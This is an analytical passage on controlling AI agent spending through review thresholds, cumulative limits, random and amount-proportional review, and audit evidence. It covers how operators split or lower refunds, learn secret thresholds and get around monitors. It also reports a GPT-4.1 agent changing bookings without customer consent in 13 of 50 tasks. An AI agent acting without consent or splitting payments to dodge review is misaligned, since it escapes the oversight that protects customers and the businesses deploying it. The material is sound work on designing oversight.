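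Many systems limit both the size of each transaction and the total for the month. *Provable Compliance* (2026), by Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, who are executives of the identity and payments company ChainIT, gives an example. A company lets its purchasing agent pay for approved cloud services, up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month. The agent could make six payments of $3,800 in a month, for a total of $22,800. A seventh would not pass, because it would bring the total to $26,600.

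The two caps limit how much the agent can spend without review, but they do not prevent every split. The agent could pay a $20,000 bill in four parts of $5,000 and stay within both caps. To catch this, the company would also need a limit per supplier or per invoice. In another of ChainIT's examples, a finance director needs a second approver for a wire above $25,000. If that rule applied only to single wires, the director could move $60,000 in three wires of $20,000 without a second approval.

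### Reserving the money first

A cumulative limit can fail when agents act in parallel. Suppose two copies of the contractor's agent each request a $400 refund on the same order at the same moment. The retailer's software checks both requests before recording either refund, so it uses a previous total of zero each time and approves both as within the $500 limit. The retailer then pays $800.

Blackburn and colleagues avoid this by reserving part of the limit before each payment. The software checks the remaining limit and deducts the new amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The first request reserves $400 and leaves $100, so the second fails. If the first payment then fails, the software can release the reservation, but it should first confirm that no money left the account. Otherwise a delayed payment and its replacement could both go out.

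After the reservation, the system issues a credential that works once, for one exact transaction. The credential is tied to a digest, a short code computed from details such as the payer, recipient, amount and currency. Changing any of these details produces a different digest, so the credential no longer matches. This would also stop the contractor from getting a $450 refund through the gate and amending it to $900 two minutes later.

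The white paper describes a design but reports no tests of it. ChainIT lists several parts as still in development or only proposed, and enforcement by partner payment systems depends on those partners. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that the design would not stop people who satisfy its formal rules from colluding.

### Sharing a limit with sub-agents

An agent that delegates work can multiply its spending limit. If an agent with a $500 limit starts ten sub-agents and each receives its own $500, together they can spend $5,000. *Concordat*, an open-source library for controlling agents written by independent researcher Sikaroudi (2026), prevents this by deducting each sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. An agent with $500 that gives a sub-agent $200 keeps $300, and the total stays at $500 however many times they divide it. A sub-agent also cannot have an unlimited budget if its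 parent's is limited.

An early version accepted negative allowances. A parent agent with $500 could give a sub-agent −$200 and end up with 500 − (−200) = $700. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version, but the bug shows that shared limits need to be tested with absurd inputs too.

Concordat counts the text a model processes and the tools it calls, but the application has to report dollar amounts. If the contractor runs the application, the contractor again supplies those figures. The retailer should use its own payment records to count dollars against the budget.

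Sikaroudi's experiments concern a different rule, which required an airline agent to get a customer's explicit "yes" before changing a booking. When simulated customers pressed it to hurry, a standard GPT-4.1 agent made changes without that "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks. Concordat's agent never did, but this result was guaranteed because the software and the scoring used the same definition of "yes". The standard agent's failures are a reason to enforce a spending limit in software and not only in the agent's instructions, but they do not show whether operators would find ways around the limit.

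### Where the sum breaks down

An operator can evade a check on summed payments by making each payment under a different key, such as a different card. FEDweek reported that a manager at the US Commerce Department had five employees split monthly telecommunications bills across their purchase cards. It also reported that cardholders in the same unit at the Interior Department appeared to split purchases by buying from one vendor on the same day. Searching each card separately would miss both patterns, just as checking each customer separately would miss the linked customers in the Ukrainian currency exchanges. The auditors could also group purchases by office. The retailer could also group returns by delivery address, but this would link housemates who each return something.

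A total that resets at fixed times can miss spending or deposits split across the reset. With a cap of $25,000 per calendar month, an agent could spend $25,000 on 31 October and another $25,000 the next day. The cash rule has the same weakness, since $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday fall on different business days. But it treats night, weekend and holiday deposits as received on the next business day, so cash deposited on Saturday normally counts with Monday's.

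A window that moves with each action, as in the formula above, stops operators from splitting payments across a fixed calendar boundary, but they can still wait for earlier payments to drop out of the window. With a one-day window per order, the contractor could pay the second $400 a day later. At the earlier figure of $5 per day of delay, this would cost less than a $15 review. With a 90-day window, waiting would cost $450.

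Privacy also limits how companies can link records. A retailer may have no right to combine household, device and payment records that it collected for other reasons, and two companies may be unable to share them. ChainIT's design attaches a permitted purpose to each piece of evidence and gives a payment partner only what it needs to enforce a decision. This protects customers but would make it harder for the partner to notice that two accounts belong to one person. Matching on scrambled card numbers reveals less about customers, but someone with two cards looks like two people.

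A cumulative limit is also a threshold, so the operator may start to keep the total just below it. On an $800 claim, the contractor could refund $500 and give the other $300 as store credit. The retailer should therefore also run the clustering test on each order's total, including store credit. A monthly cap is harder to test because one contractor produces only 12 totals a year. A payment company with 500 operators would have 6,000, but some honest operators would also finish near the cap because they treat it as a budget. Neither Blackburn and colleagues nor Sikaroudi tested whether operators adjust their totals to stay below cumulative limits.

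A contractor that has nearly used up its monthly cap may also delay refunds until the next month. The retailer can look for longer gaps between claims and refunds in the last days of the month. If a contractor uses a fresh account for each payment and keeps every total small, neither the sums nor the delays will reveal it, and the retailer will have to check a random sample of refunds.

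## Random and size-proportional review

The retailer can catch split refunds that it cannot link to each other by picking some refunds below the $500 line at random and having its staff compare them with the customers' original claims. A $400 refund looks ordinary in the log, but a reviewer who sees that the customer claimed $800 will ask about the other $400.

Let q be the probability that the retailer checks a refund below the line, and d the probability that the reviewer recognises shaping when it is there. (In the earlier formula for the cost of a review, these letters stood for the chance of refusal and the cost of delay.) The retailer catches any one piece of a split refund with probability qd and misses all n pieces with probability (1 − qd)ⁿ. It therefore catches the split with probability

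1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ.

The contractor avoids one review, which would cost it c, and pays s for each extra payment. A penalty P makes splitting unprofitable if

P × [1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ] > c − (n − 1)s.

Suppose the retailer checks 2 per cent of refunds and its reviewers recognise half of the shaped ones. With the earlier values of $15 for c and 5 cents for s, the penalties are:

| Pieces | Chance of catching the split | Penalty needed |
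|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | $751 |
| 3 | 3.0% | $502 |
| 5 | 4.9% | $302 |
| 10 | 9.6% | $152 |

Each extra piece gives the retailer another chance to catch the split, but the contractor still avoids only one review. A $5,000 refund must be split into at least ten pieces to stay within the $500 threshold, so a penalty of about $150 is enough to deter the split. A $900 refund needs only two pieces, so the penalty has to be about $750.

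These penalties do not include the cost of the check. If a random check delayed refunds and led to refusals as often as an ordinary review, it would cost the contractor an average of 30 cents per piece, or 2 per cent of $15.

Lowering a refund is harder to deter than splitting it, because it leaves only one payment to check. A contractor that lowers a $501 refund to $500 saves $14.80 and faces a 1 per cent chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to be about $1,480 to deter this.

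The formula treats the checks as independent, but reviewers who miss one piece may miss the others for the same reason, such as lacking access to the original claim. If a reviewer would recognise either every piece of a given split or none, the chance of catching a split into 100 pieces would be 43 per cent instead of 63 per cent, and it could never exceed d, however many pieces there were.

However, the more refunds the contractor splits, the more likely it is to be caught. If its agent follows one instruction to split each of 100 refunds in two, the retailer has an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one. The retailer can then read the instruction and search the log for other refunds that fit it.

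### Making the chance of review rise with the amount

A flat 2 per cent check leaves the $500 line in place, so the contractor still has a reason to split refunds. The retailer could instead remove the line and make the probability of review proportional to the amount. If a refund of x dollars has an x/1000 probability of review, up to certainty at $1,000, an $800 refund has an 80 per cent chance of review. Two $400 refunds have a 40 per cent chance each, so splitting costs the contractor 5 cents without lowering the expected number of reviews, which is still 0.8.

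Other curves give different results. The table shows the expected number of reviews for an $800 claim.

| Probability of review | One payment of $800 | Two of $400 | Four of $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain above $500, otherwise zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (x/1000)², which bends upward | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| x/1000, a straight line | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| √(x/1000), which bends downward | 0.89 | 1.26 | 1.79 |

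Let p(x) be the probability of review for a refund of x dollars, with p(0) = 0. If the curve bends upward, it runs below the straight line from zero to the point for the whole refund. When the refund is split, a piece of size a therefore has a review probability of less than (a/x)p(x). The fractions a/x add up to 1 across all the pieces, so together the pieces lead to fewer than p(x) expected reviews. If the curve bends downward, it runs above the line, and the pieces lead to more than p(x) expected reviews.

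If each review costs the contractor $15, splitting the $800 refund in two lowers its expected review costs by $4.80 under the squared rule and raises them by $5.56 under the square-root rule. A rule under which the chance of review rises more slowly as refunds get larger therefore deters splitting without a penalty, but it sends many more small refunds to review.

Increasing the chance of review in a straight line with refund size also removes most of the reason to lower a refund. Each dollar the contractor takes off reduces the chance of review by a tenth of a percentage point and saves the contractor 1.5 cents, but costs it 20 cents. Refunds in the log should therefore not cluster at any particular amount.

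If the contractor splits the $800 refund in half, the expected number of reviews stays the same, but staff are less likely to see any part of the claim. When each payment is selected for review independently, that chance falls from 80 to 64 per cent, because staff sometimes review both halves. With 80 payments of $10, it falls to 55 per cent. This matters when a single review is enough to expose the whole claim.

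### Sampling dollars instead of payments

Monetary unit sampling, a method auditors use, can close this gap. Auditors select individual dollars and examine the transactions that contain them. A $40 transaction contains 40 sampling units, as Dummies' *How Does Monetary Unit Sampling Work?* explains, so it is 40 times as likely to be selected as a $1 transaction. To draw a sample of 96 from accounts totaling $300,000, the auditor puts the accounts in order and selects one dollar in every $3,125.

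The retailer could pick a random starting point and then select every thousandth dollar it refunds. Any refund of $1,000 or more would contain a selected dollar, and a smaller refund of x dollars would contain one with probability x/1000. If the retailer first sorts its refunds by order number, two $400 refunds on the same order form an $800 block, which has an 80 per cent chance of containing a selected dollar, however many pieces the $800 is split into. If the contractor has booked the pieces under different orders, sorting does not bring them together, and the chance of selecting at least one of them may be lower.

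The retailer can also use the sample to estimate its losses. Each selected dollar represents $1,000 of refunds. If a reviewer finds that $100 of a selected $400 refund was not owed, a quarter of that refund was wrong, so the estimated loss rises by a quarter of $1,000, or $250.

Monetary unit sampling is current practice, and GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026) contains revised model paperwork for it. But according to HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a guide to audit software, the method works best when few items are wrong, overstatements are more likely than understatements, and no item has a zero value. If the contractor enters a $900 refund as $450 and later amends it, a sample of the entered amounts is half as likely to include it. The retailer should therefore sample the amounts that left its account.

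If the chance of review depended only on dollar value, an action with none, such as deleting a customer's record, would never be reviewed. Adding a small flat probability for every action solves this and also discourages splitting. If the chance of review is 2 per cent plus x/1000, where x is the action's value in dollars, the expected number of reviews for an $800 refund is 0.82 if the contractor pays it once and 1.00 if it pays it in ten pieces.

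*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) considers how to estimate the true value of a company's transactions with as little manual work as possible. An auditor who wants to be certain of the estimate should start with the largest transactions and stop once the rest are too small to matter. An auditor who accepts a small risk of error, such as 1 per cent, can stop much earlier by sampling at random and adjusting the sampling probabilities after each result. Random sampling has a second advantage for the retailer, because a contractor that can predict where a largest-first review will stop can split refunds to stay below that amount.

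### Field experiments on audit risk

Two large field experiments tested whether people steal less when an audit becomes more likely. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Some villages, chosen at random, learned before construction started that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project. The others had about a 4 per cent chance of being audited. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

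Olken measured the missing money independently of the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. He compared the cost estimated from this data with the cost the village had reported. Since some material always disappears during construction, he also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

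In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7 per cent of the reported spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages that expected an audit. The difference of 8.5 percentage points was not quite significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.058). When culverts, retaining walls and similar works were included, the difference was 9.1 points and significant. One version of the analysis put the effect on the roads alone at only 4.8 points. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that were also audited during construction did no better than the rest. The threat of an audit therefore probably mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

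Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but these were usually breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, and rarely proof of theft. Village officials were also rarely prosecuted. In the deterrence formula, Olken raised q from 4 to 100 per cent, while d and the penalty remained low. The audits had the strongest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose.

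The auditors did not examine who had worked on the roads, and officials in the audited villages gave more of the jobs to their relatives. Olken suggests that one form of corruption may have replaced another, though officials might also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well. A retailer that samples only refunds for review could see a similar shift to store credit.

The increase in audit risk was smaller in Brazil, where the federal audit agency chooses municipalities by lottery. For *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Litschig and Zamboni (2018) worked with the agency to select 120 municipalities at random. In May 2009 the agency told their mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 a year later, a risk of 25 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for the roughly 5,400 other municipalities.

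The higher risk reduced the share of audited procurement money involved in corruption by about 10 percentage points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption by about 15. Most of the reduction came from purchases in which officials had discretion over the supplier. Open auctions had less corruption to begin with, and the higher risk had no effect on them.

Litschig and Zamboni found no effect on health services, although patients reported absent doctors and clinics that were closed during opening hours. They point out that health workers risked at most their jobs, and that auditors could seldom prove a complaint. Procurement officials risked fines and prison, and had to document each step of a purchase. Like those purchases, the contractor's refunds all leave a record, but the contractor risks only the penalties in its contract. Litschig and Zamboni could not rule out that officials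 moved corruption to funds the agency did not audit, or to a later year.

A higher audit risk can also have side effects. Ramos (2018), in *Estimating the nature of political corruption*, found that Brazilian mayors who were more likely to be audited requested less money for infrastructure. This may have prevented some corruption, but it may also have deprived residents of useful projects. The retailer should similarly check whether random review leads the contractor to turn down valid claims.

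Deterrence depends on how likely the operator thinks a review is, which may differ from the true probability. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* notes that Brazilian mayors are not perfectly informed about their audit risk, so an audit can change the risk they expect in future. In Indonesia, the first round of audits served mainly to convince villages that the threat was real. The retailer can publish its rate of random review and tell the contractor each month how many refunds it checked.

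Neither experiment involved a review threshold or an AI agent. They show that people respond to audit risk when auditors can prove wrongdoing and punishment follows, but they don't show whether a $750 penalty would deter a refund contractor.

### What US Bank found below its line

Checks below a review threshold also show whether the threshold is in the right place. US Bank had this information for years and did not act on it, according to facts its parent company agreed to in the *Statement of Facts* of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

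The bank's monitoring software scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer. The bank had the software produce a fixed number of alerts each month instead of investigating everything above a certain score. It cut that number from a high of 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank was growing. The bank also ran 22 rules to look for suspicious patterns, and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers set off alerts for wire transfers, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

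The bank set these limits largely according to the size of its staff, which included only 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period. Each limit acted as a review threshold that rose whenever suspicious activity increased, because the same number of alerts then covered a smaller share of that activity.

From at least 2007, the bank tested some of its limits by having investigators review a sample of alerts just below them. By October 2009 they had examined 47 items less than 10 per cent below a limit, and 17 of these led to a suspicious activity report. An internal memo gave the rate as 26 per cent, but 17 out of 47 is 36 per cent. The sample was small, so the true rate could have been from about a quarter to a half. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported rates of 30 to 80 per cent for the four rules tested over the past year. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty*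 (2018) gives the average for that year as 50 per cent.

Staff wanted to lower the limits, but the bank did not have enough investigators to handle more alerts. It stopped the tests in April 2012. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers concerned would eventually exceed the limits anyway, but fewer than half did in the bank's own small sample. The bank admitted that it stopped mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity it lacked the resources to deal with.

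A new compliance officer later ordered the bank to stop generating a fixed number of alerts from the scoring system. In February 2013 the bank switched to a fixed score threshold, but chose one that would produce about 500 alerts a month, so little changed.

When the bank later re-examined six months of transactions without the old restrictions, it found another 24,179 alerts and filed 2,121 reports, covering about $719 million. It filed roughly one report for every 11 alerts, a much lower rate than in the samples. The two rates are not directly comparable because the re-examination also covered money transfers that the bank had never monitored. But we would expect a lower rate further below the threshold, so a sample taken just below it should not be treated as representative of everything beneath it.

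The parent company agreed to pay $528 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*), and FinCEN's agreement added $70 million. The documents contain no claim that customers adjusted their transactions to stay below the limits.

### Using the sample to place the line

The retailer can use a sample of refunds from just below $500 in the same way. If staff would have refused a share h of the sampled refunds, and each refusal would have saved v dollars on average, reviewing one more such refund is worth hv dollars. The $500 threshold is too high if hv is greater than the cost of a review.

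Suppose a review takes five minutes at $60 an hour, and so costs $5. The retailer samples 200 refunds between $450 and $500, and its staff would have refused ten of them. Each review would have saved about $24 on average (5 per cent of about $475), so reviewing these refunds would be worthwhile. If staff would have refused only one, the average saving would be about $2.40, which is less than the cost of a review.

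Before lowering the threshold, the retailer should also sample refunds between $400 and $450. If 5 per cent of those are bad too, the threshold is probably too high. If almost none are, the contractor may be moving bad refunds to just below $500. Lowering the threshold to $450 would then only move the cluster to just below $450, and the retailer would do better to make the probability of review rise with the refund amount.

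### Reviewer load

Random review takes staff time that could go to reviewing larger refunds. If the retailer pays 10,000 refunds averaging $80, reviewing each refund of x dollars with probability x/1000 produces 800 reviews, or slightly fewer if some refunds exceed $1,000. At five minutes each, these reviews take 67 hours and cost $4,000, which is half a per cent of the $800,000 refunded. Checking a flat 2 per cent of refunds produces 200 reviews and costs $1,000.

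The retailer can reduce the load by using a gentler slope. With x/4000, it would review 200 refunds, and the contractor would still gain nothing by splitting. But an $800 refund would have only a 20 per cent chance of review, so more bad refunds would get through. With x/500, the retailer would keep its promise to review everything above $500, but the load would double to 1,600. The square-root rule could require as many as 2,800 reviews.

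If the $500 line were kept and x/1000 used only below it, the contractor would still split refunds, although it would gain much less than before. The probability of review would jump from 50 to 100 per cent at the line, so an $800 refund would get one review if left whole but an expected 0.8 reviews if split in half. Splitting it would save the contractor $3 on review and cost 5 cents in extra processing.

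Under a proportional rule, the reviewers' workload depends on the dollars refunded, not the number of payments. The contractor therefore cannot overwhelm them by splitting the same refunds into thousands of pieces, as it could under a flat check.

### Selection by lot

Random selection treats similar customers differently. If two people make identical $80 claims, one may get the money at once while the other waits for a reviewer. The one who waits may be dissatisfied, even though both had the same 8 per cent chance of review. The retailer can avoid the delay by paying small refunds first and checking them afterwards. It may not recover the money from the customer, but it can still deter shaping by penalising the contractor.

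The contractor may also suspect that the retailer is singling it out. Brazil's audit agency dealt with this kind of suspicion by using a popular national lottery's machinery to choose which municipalities to audit, and broadcasting the results. The retailer could have an outside auditor make the draw, or keep a record that shows how it chose each refund to review.

The contractor may also be able to avoid review by cancelling a refund request selected for review and submitting it again. If an $800 refund has a 20 per cent chance of avoiding review on each attempt, the chance that at least one of three attempts avoids it is 49 per cent. The retailer should apply the original selection to any later request on the same order.

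### Measuring what reviewers catch

Review does not deter splitting if reviewers approve the split refunds they see. The deterrence formula multiplies the probability of review, q, by the probability that the reviewer catches the split, d, so raising d from 50 to 90 per cent has the same effect as raising q from 2 to 3.6 per cent. Either change would reduce the penalty needed to deter a split in two from about $750 to $420.

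The retailer can measure d with seeded test cases, which are refunds whose correct decision it already knows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding such cases to the stream of approvals and counting how many the reviewers catch. The cases can be invented or based on past incidents. For a past incident, someone with plenty of time should first establish the correct decision, and the organisation can then compare it with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

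In Anthropic's trial, which was a test of this kind, testers refused dangerous commands only 13.6 per cent of the time. If the retailer's reviewers recognised split refunds at the same rate, checking 2 per cent of refunds would require a penalty of about $2,750 to deter splitting a refund in two.

Suppose the retailer seeds 40 split refunds over several months and the reviewers recognise 20. The best estimate of d is 50 per cent, but the true figure could be as low as 34 per cent. To be safe, the retailer should use the lower figure to set the penalty, which raises it from $750 to about $1,100. It should also seed other kinds of shaping, since a reviewer who notices two payments on one order may miss a customer wrongly marked as trusted.

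The seeded cases have to look like real ones and be rare. If one refund in five is a test, reviewers will expect to find something wrong and check more carefully than usual, and the retailer will overestimate d. The retailer must also make sure its software never pays a seeded refund.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests tracking the detection rate together with queue length and time spent on each approval. If requests exceed what reviewers can handle, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Tired reviewers catch less, so the retailer should seed cases at busy times and late in shifts as well as on quiet mornings.

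The results should go to someone whose budget does not pay for the reviewers. At US Bank, the compliance managers who received the test results also had to work with a fixed number of investigators, and it was easier for them to end the tests than to act on the results.

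## Secret thresholds, moving thresholds and readings that are hard to falsify

Random review can deter a contractor that knows the exact review threshold. The retailer could also keep the threshold secret. With the earlier costs of $15 per review and 20 cents for each dollar taken off a refund, the contractor no longer gains by lowering refunds once its uncertainty about the threshold spans more than $75.

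However, the contractor can narrow down the threshold by watching which refunds the gate holds. Suppose refunds are spread evenly between zero and $1,000. After n refunds, the gap between the largest that passed and the smallest that was held averages about $2,000/n, so it shrinks to $75 after about 27 refunds. A contractor that issues 300 refunds a day would reach that number in a little over two hours of ordinary business.

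A score with many inputs takes longer to work out. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) recounts a case that Bloomberg covered in 2015. A fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a phone-based lender's approvals for several months, worked out the secret rule, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

The retailer can slow this learning by paying refunds first and reviewing them afterwards, but then it can't stop a bad payment. It can also hold some small refunds at random, so that a hold no longer proves a refund was above the threshold, but this takes up reviewers' time. The Danish bank whose confidential thresholds showed no sign of a leak had an advantage over the retailer, because customers don't normally learn that a transaction has raised an alert.

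Secrecy also makes work harder for honest contractors. A contractor that does not know the threshold cannot tell a customer whether a $480 refund will arrive today or after a review, or check whether the retailer applied its own rule correctly. A secret threshold also weakens the retailer's case in a dispute, because the retailer would have to show that the contractor knew the threshold, as with the US structuring offence.

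A compromise is to disclose part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies an organisation that publishes a set of possible rules, including the real one, to people who already have beliefs about which rule is likely. Choosing the best set is NP-hard if those beliefs can take any form, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. When the rule is a single threshold, the retailer can simply announce that the threshold lies between $400 and $600, a range wide enough to make lowering refunds unprofitable. Contractors can still plan for refunds below $400 or above $600. But the range narrows as refunds pass or fail, unless the threshold moves.

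### Moving the line

If the retailer picks a new threshold at random between $400 and $600 for every refund, the contractor can't use past results to predict the next threshold. The chance of review rises linearly from zero at $400 to 100% at $600. If refunds are equally common across that range, reviewers have the same workload as with a fixed $500 threshold. The retailer reviews a quarter of its $450 refunds but lets a quarter of its $550 refunds through. Splitting a refund into payments below $400 still avoids review.

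*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study by Björkegren and colleagues, argues that a random rule may be harder to manipulate but leaves people unsure how they will be judged. The retailer can partly address this by publishing the range and the odds, because knowing them doesn't help the contractor.

Changing the threshold once a month does much less to deter shaping. If the retailer announces the change, the contractor only has to edit one number in its agent's instructions, and even if it doesn't, a contractor handling many refunds can find the new threshold within hours. Each change also alters the number of refunds sent for review, and an honest contractor may look evasive if its agent still escalates claims at the old threshold.

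Monthly changes are more useful as a source of evidence, as Colombia's yearly changes were for procurement researchers. Suppose the retailer randomly picks six months of the year for a $450 threshold and uses $550 in the other six. Each month it counts the refunds between $425 and $450. If the contractor ignores the threshold, the counts should not depend on which one applied. If all six of the $450 months have higher counts than any of the $550 months, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 924, because there are 924 ways to choose six months from 12. The retailer does not need to fit a curve, and the random selection makes seasonal demand an unlikely explanation. The retailer still could not tell whether the contractor was shaping refunds to avoid review or responding honestly to the limit.

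If the retailer draws a separate review threshold at random for each refund and keeps it secret, refunds should be about as common just below their own thresholds as just above them. A surplus just below would suggest that the contractor can see the thresholds. The retailer should record every threshold so that it can make this comparison.

### Setting the line below the amount that matters

The retailer could also accept that the contractor will lower some refunds, and set the threshold to allow for it. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) summarises a 2022 result by the economists Perez-Richet and Skreta, who modelled a test whose inputs people can falsify at a cost. They found that the best test sets the pass mark above the true standard, so that even some qualified people have to make an effort to pass. They call this "productive falsification".

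In the refund example, the contractor lowers any refund that exceeds the line by less than $75. If the retailer wants to review every claim worth more than $500, it can set the line at $425. The contractor then lowers claims between $425 and $500 and leaves the larger ones for review.

The method costs honest contractors more. A contractor that never adjusts refunds to avoid review pays $15 for the review of each claim between $425 and $500, while one that lowers them pays $7.50 on average. The retailer also has to know roughly what lowering a refund costs. The method fails against an agent that can split refunds for 5 cents a payment, because no threshold is low enough to make splitting too expensive.

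*Score-based mechanisms* (2024) describes an alternative, a falsification-proof rule, under which nobody gains by falsifying and honest people are not at a disadvantage. If the chance of review is proportional to the refund, nobody gains by lowering the refund.

### Taking the reading from the system that acts

A reading is harder to falsify if it comes from the system that carries out the action. The retailer's payment software records the amount, recipient and order for each payment before the money is sent. If the gate uses those records, the contractor can't get a $900 payment through by declaring it as $450. Similarly, a gate that meters an advertising campaign can hold it when actual spending reaches $500, whatever the estimate was.

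The retailer also has to decide when to take the reading. US regulators faced this problem with driver-assistance systems, which can steer and brake for the driver. Carmakers must report certain crashes in which such a system was in use, but the system may switch off, or the driver may take over, just before impact. A reading taken at the moment of the crash would then show the system as off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's 2021 standing order therefore counts the system as in use if it was active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The agency kept that window in its June 2025 revision.

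A retailer that reviews only the refunds an agent issues needs a similar rule. Otherwise the contractor could have its agent handle the whole claim and an employee press the final button, and the log would record a refund by a person. The retailer could count a refund as the agent's if the agent had worked on the order within a set period beforehand. A 24-hour period would be too short because the contractor can wait a day, whereas a driver can rarely foresee a crash 30 seconds ahead. If waiting costs the contractor $5 a day and a review costs it $15, the period has to be at least three days. Covering the whole life of the order would be safer.

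Accurate readings do not prevent splitting, so the retailer still has to add up related refunds.

### Binding an approval to one transaction

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, ties an approval to an exact transaction, as ChainIT's single-use credentials do. According to AP2's website, today's payment systems are built on the assumption that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted site, and this assumption fails when an agent starts the payment.

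The protocol records permission in mandates, digital contracts with a cryptographic signature that makes tampering detectable. American Banker's *What banks need to know about Google's AI agent protocol* gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to find a gold watch. An "Intent Mandate" records the request. When the agent finds a watch, the customer signs a "Cart Mandate" for that exact watch and price. If the price later changes, the agent needs a new signature.

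This protection is weaker when nobody is present to sign. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* gives the example of concert tickets that an agent buys the moment they go on sale. The customer sets rules in advance, and the agent produces the cart mandate itself. A rule such as "tickets up to $500" is again a review threshold, and two $450 carts could each satisfy it unless the rules also cap the total.

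A retailer that sends every changed refund back through the gate may want an exception for small changes, such as a corrected delivery charge. It should measure these changes against the amount that first passed the gate. If the software allowed increases of up to 10 per cent over the latest amount, three increases could raise a $450 refund to $599 without review.

### Scores with many inputs

A risk score may combine readings that are hard to falsify with others that the operator can change in seconds. Computer scientists call the problem of designing such a score strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2016) describes it as a game in which a "Jury" chooses a rule and a "Contestant" then spends money or effort changing its inputs to get a better result.

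Suppose that moving an input by m costs the contractor km²/2, so that k measures how hard the input is to change. The input has weight w in the score, and each point off the score is worth b to the contractor. Moving the input by m therefore gains bwm. The contractor stops when a further step would cost as much as it gains, which happens at km = bw, or m = bw/k. The score then shifts by w times that amount:

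shift = bw²/k.

If b and w are both 1, an input with k = 0.5 shifts the score by 2 points, while one with k = 5 shifts it by 0.2. Halving the first input's weight cuts its shift to a quarter, or 0.5 points, because the contractor has less reason to move the input and each movement changes the score less.

With a gate, the contractor gains only if the score falls below the threshold. The cheapest way to lower the score by D points costs D²/(2S), where S is the sum of w²/k over all the inputs. With the two inputs at full weight, S is 2.2, so a contractor that would spend up to $15 to avoid a review could remove up to √(2 × 2.2 × 15), or 8.1 points. Halving the first weight lowers S to 0.7 and the limit to 4.6 points, so the contractor can get fewer risky refunds below the threshold.

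This can make the retailer's predictions less accurate, because the easily changed input may also be informative. Suppose a refund's true risk is the sum of the two inputs, which are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. If nobody manipulates the inputs, the full weights predict the risk perfectly, while halving the first weight produces an average squared error of 0.25.

Suppose that half the contractors shift both inputs as in the first calculation, the other half shift neither, and the retailer corrects for the average shift. The error is 1.21 with full weights and 0.37 with the first weight halved, including the 0.25 that the retailer gave up in accuracy. The harm comes from the difference between contractors, because if they all shifted their scores equally, the retailer could add the points back and lose nothing.

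*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) proves a more general version of this result. Data become less informative the more decisions depend on them, so a decision-maker should commit to using them less than seems best.

The commitment matters because the lower weight makes the input look more trustworthy. In the example, contractors manipulate the first input less once its weight is 0.5, so an analyst who then fitted a new score to the log would get a weight of about 0.76. If the retailer adopted that weight, manipulation would increase again and the error would rise from 0.37 to about 0.52. Frankel and Kartik contrast organisations that can commit to a rule, such as a search engine, with competitive markets such as lending, where decisions follow the current data.

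A retailer that lowers a weight should record why and keep sampling refunds below the review threshold. Otherwise nobody could later distinguish its decision from one like Bank of America's, which lowered risk weights with its caseload in mind.

The best rule can be hard to calculate. Hardt and colleagues found that, for general costs, even approximating it is NP-hard, including when the Jury already knows the right answer for everyone. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption about hard problems, finding a rule that is only better than its close neighbours is also impractical in the worst case. But Hardt and colleagues also found an efficient method for a class of simpler costs, which includes the km²/2 used here when the score is a weighted sum. A retailer with five or six inputs is unlikely to struggle with the calculation,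 but will have difficulty finding out k.

### Refitting the score after people respond

Many organisations ignore how hard each input is to change and refit their scores whenever the old ones stop working. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three inputs, the most informative of which was also the easiest to change. The standard rule's average squared error rose from 0.25 on the original data to about 4,200 once people responded to the rule.

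The second rule, fitted to the manipulated data, gave the first input almost no weight and had an error of about 1,500. People then stopped manipulating that input, so the third rule restored its full weight and the error returned to about 4,200. The rules were still swinging back and forth after 1,000 rounds. A rule that allowed for manipulation from the start had an error of about 7 both in use and on the original, unmanipulated data, where the standard rule did much better.

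These parameters were chosen to make the standard approach fail, and refitting can work better. In a similar simulation in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, each new rule used data from all earlier rounds instead of only the last one. Three refits reduced the error from about 3,960 to 4.4, compared with 1.9 for the rule that anticipated manipulation. A retailer that refits its score therefore has reason to keep its old logs, though it would still make large errors in the early rounds.

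### Paying people in Kenya to change how they use their phones

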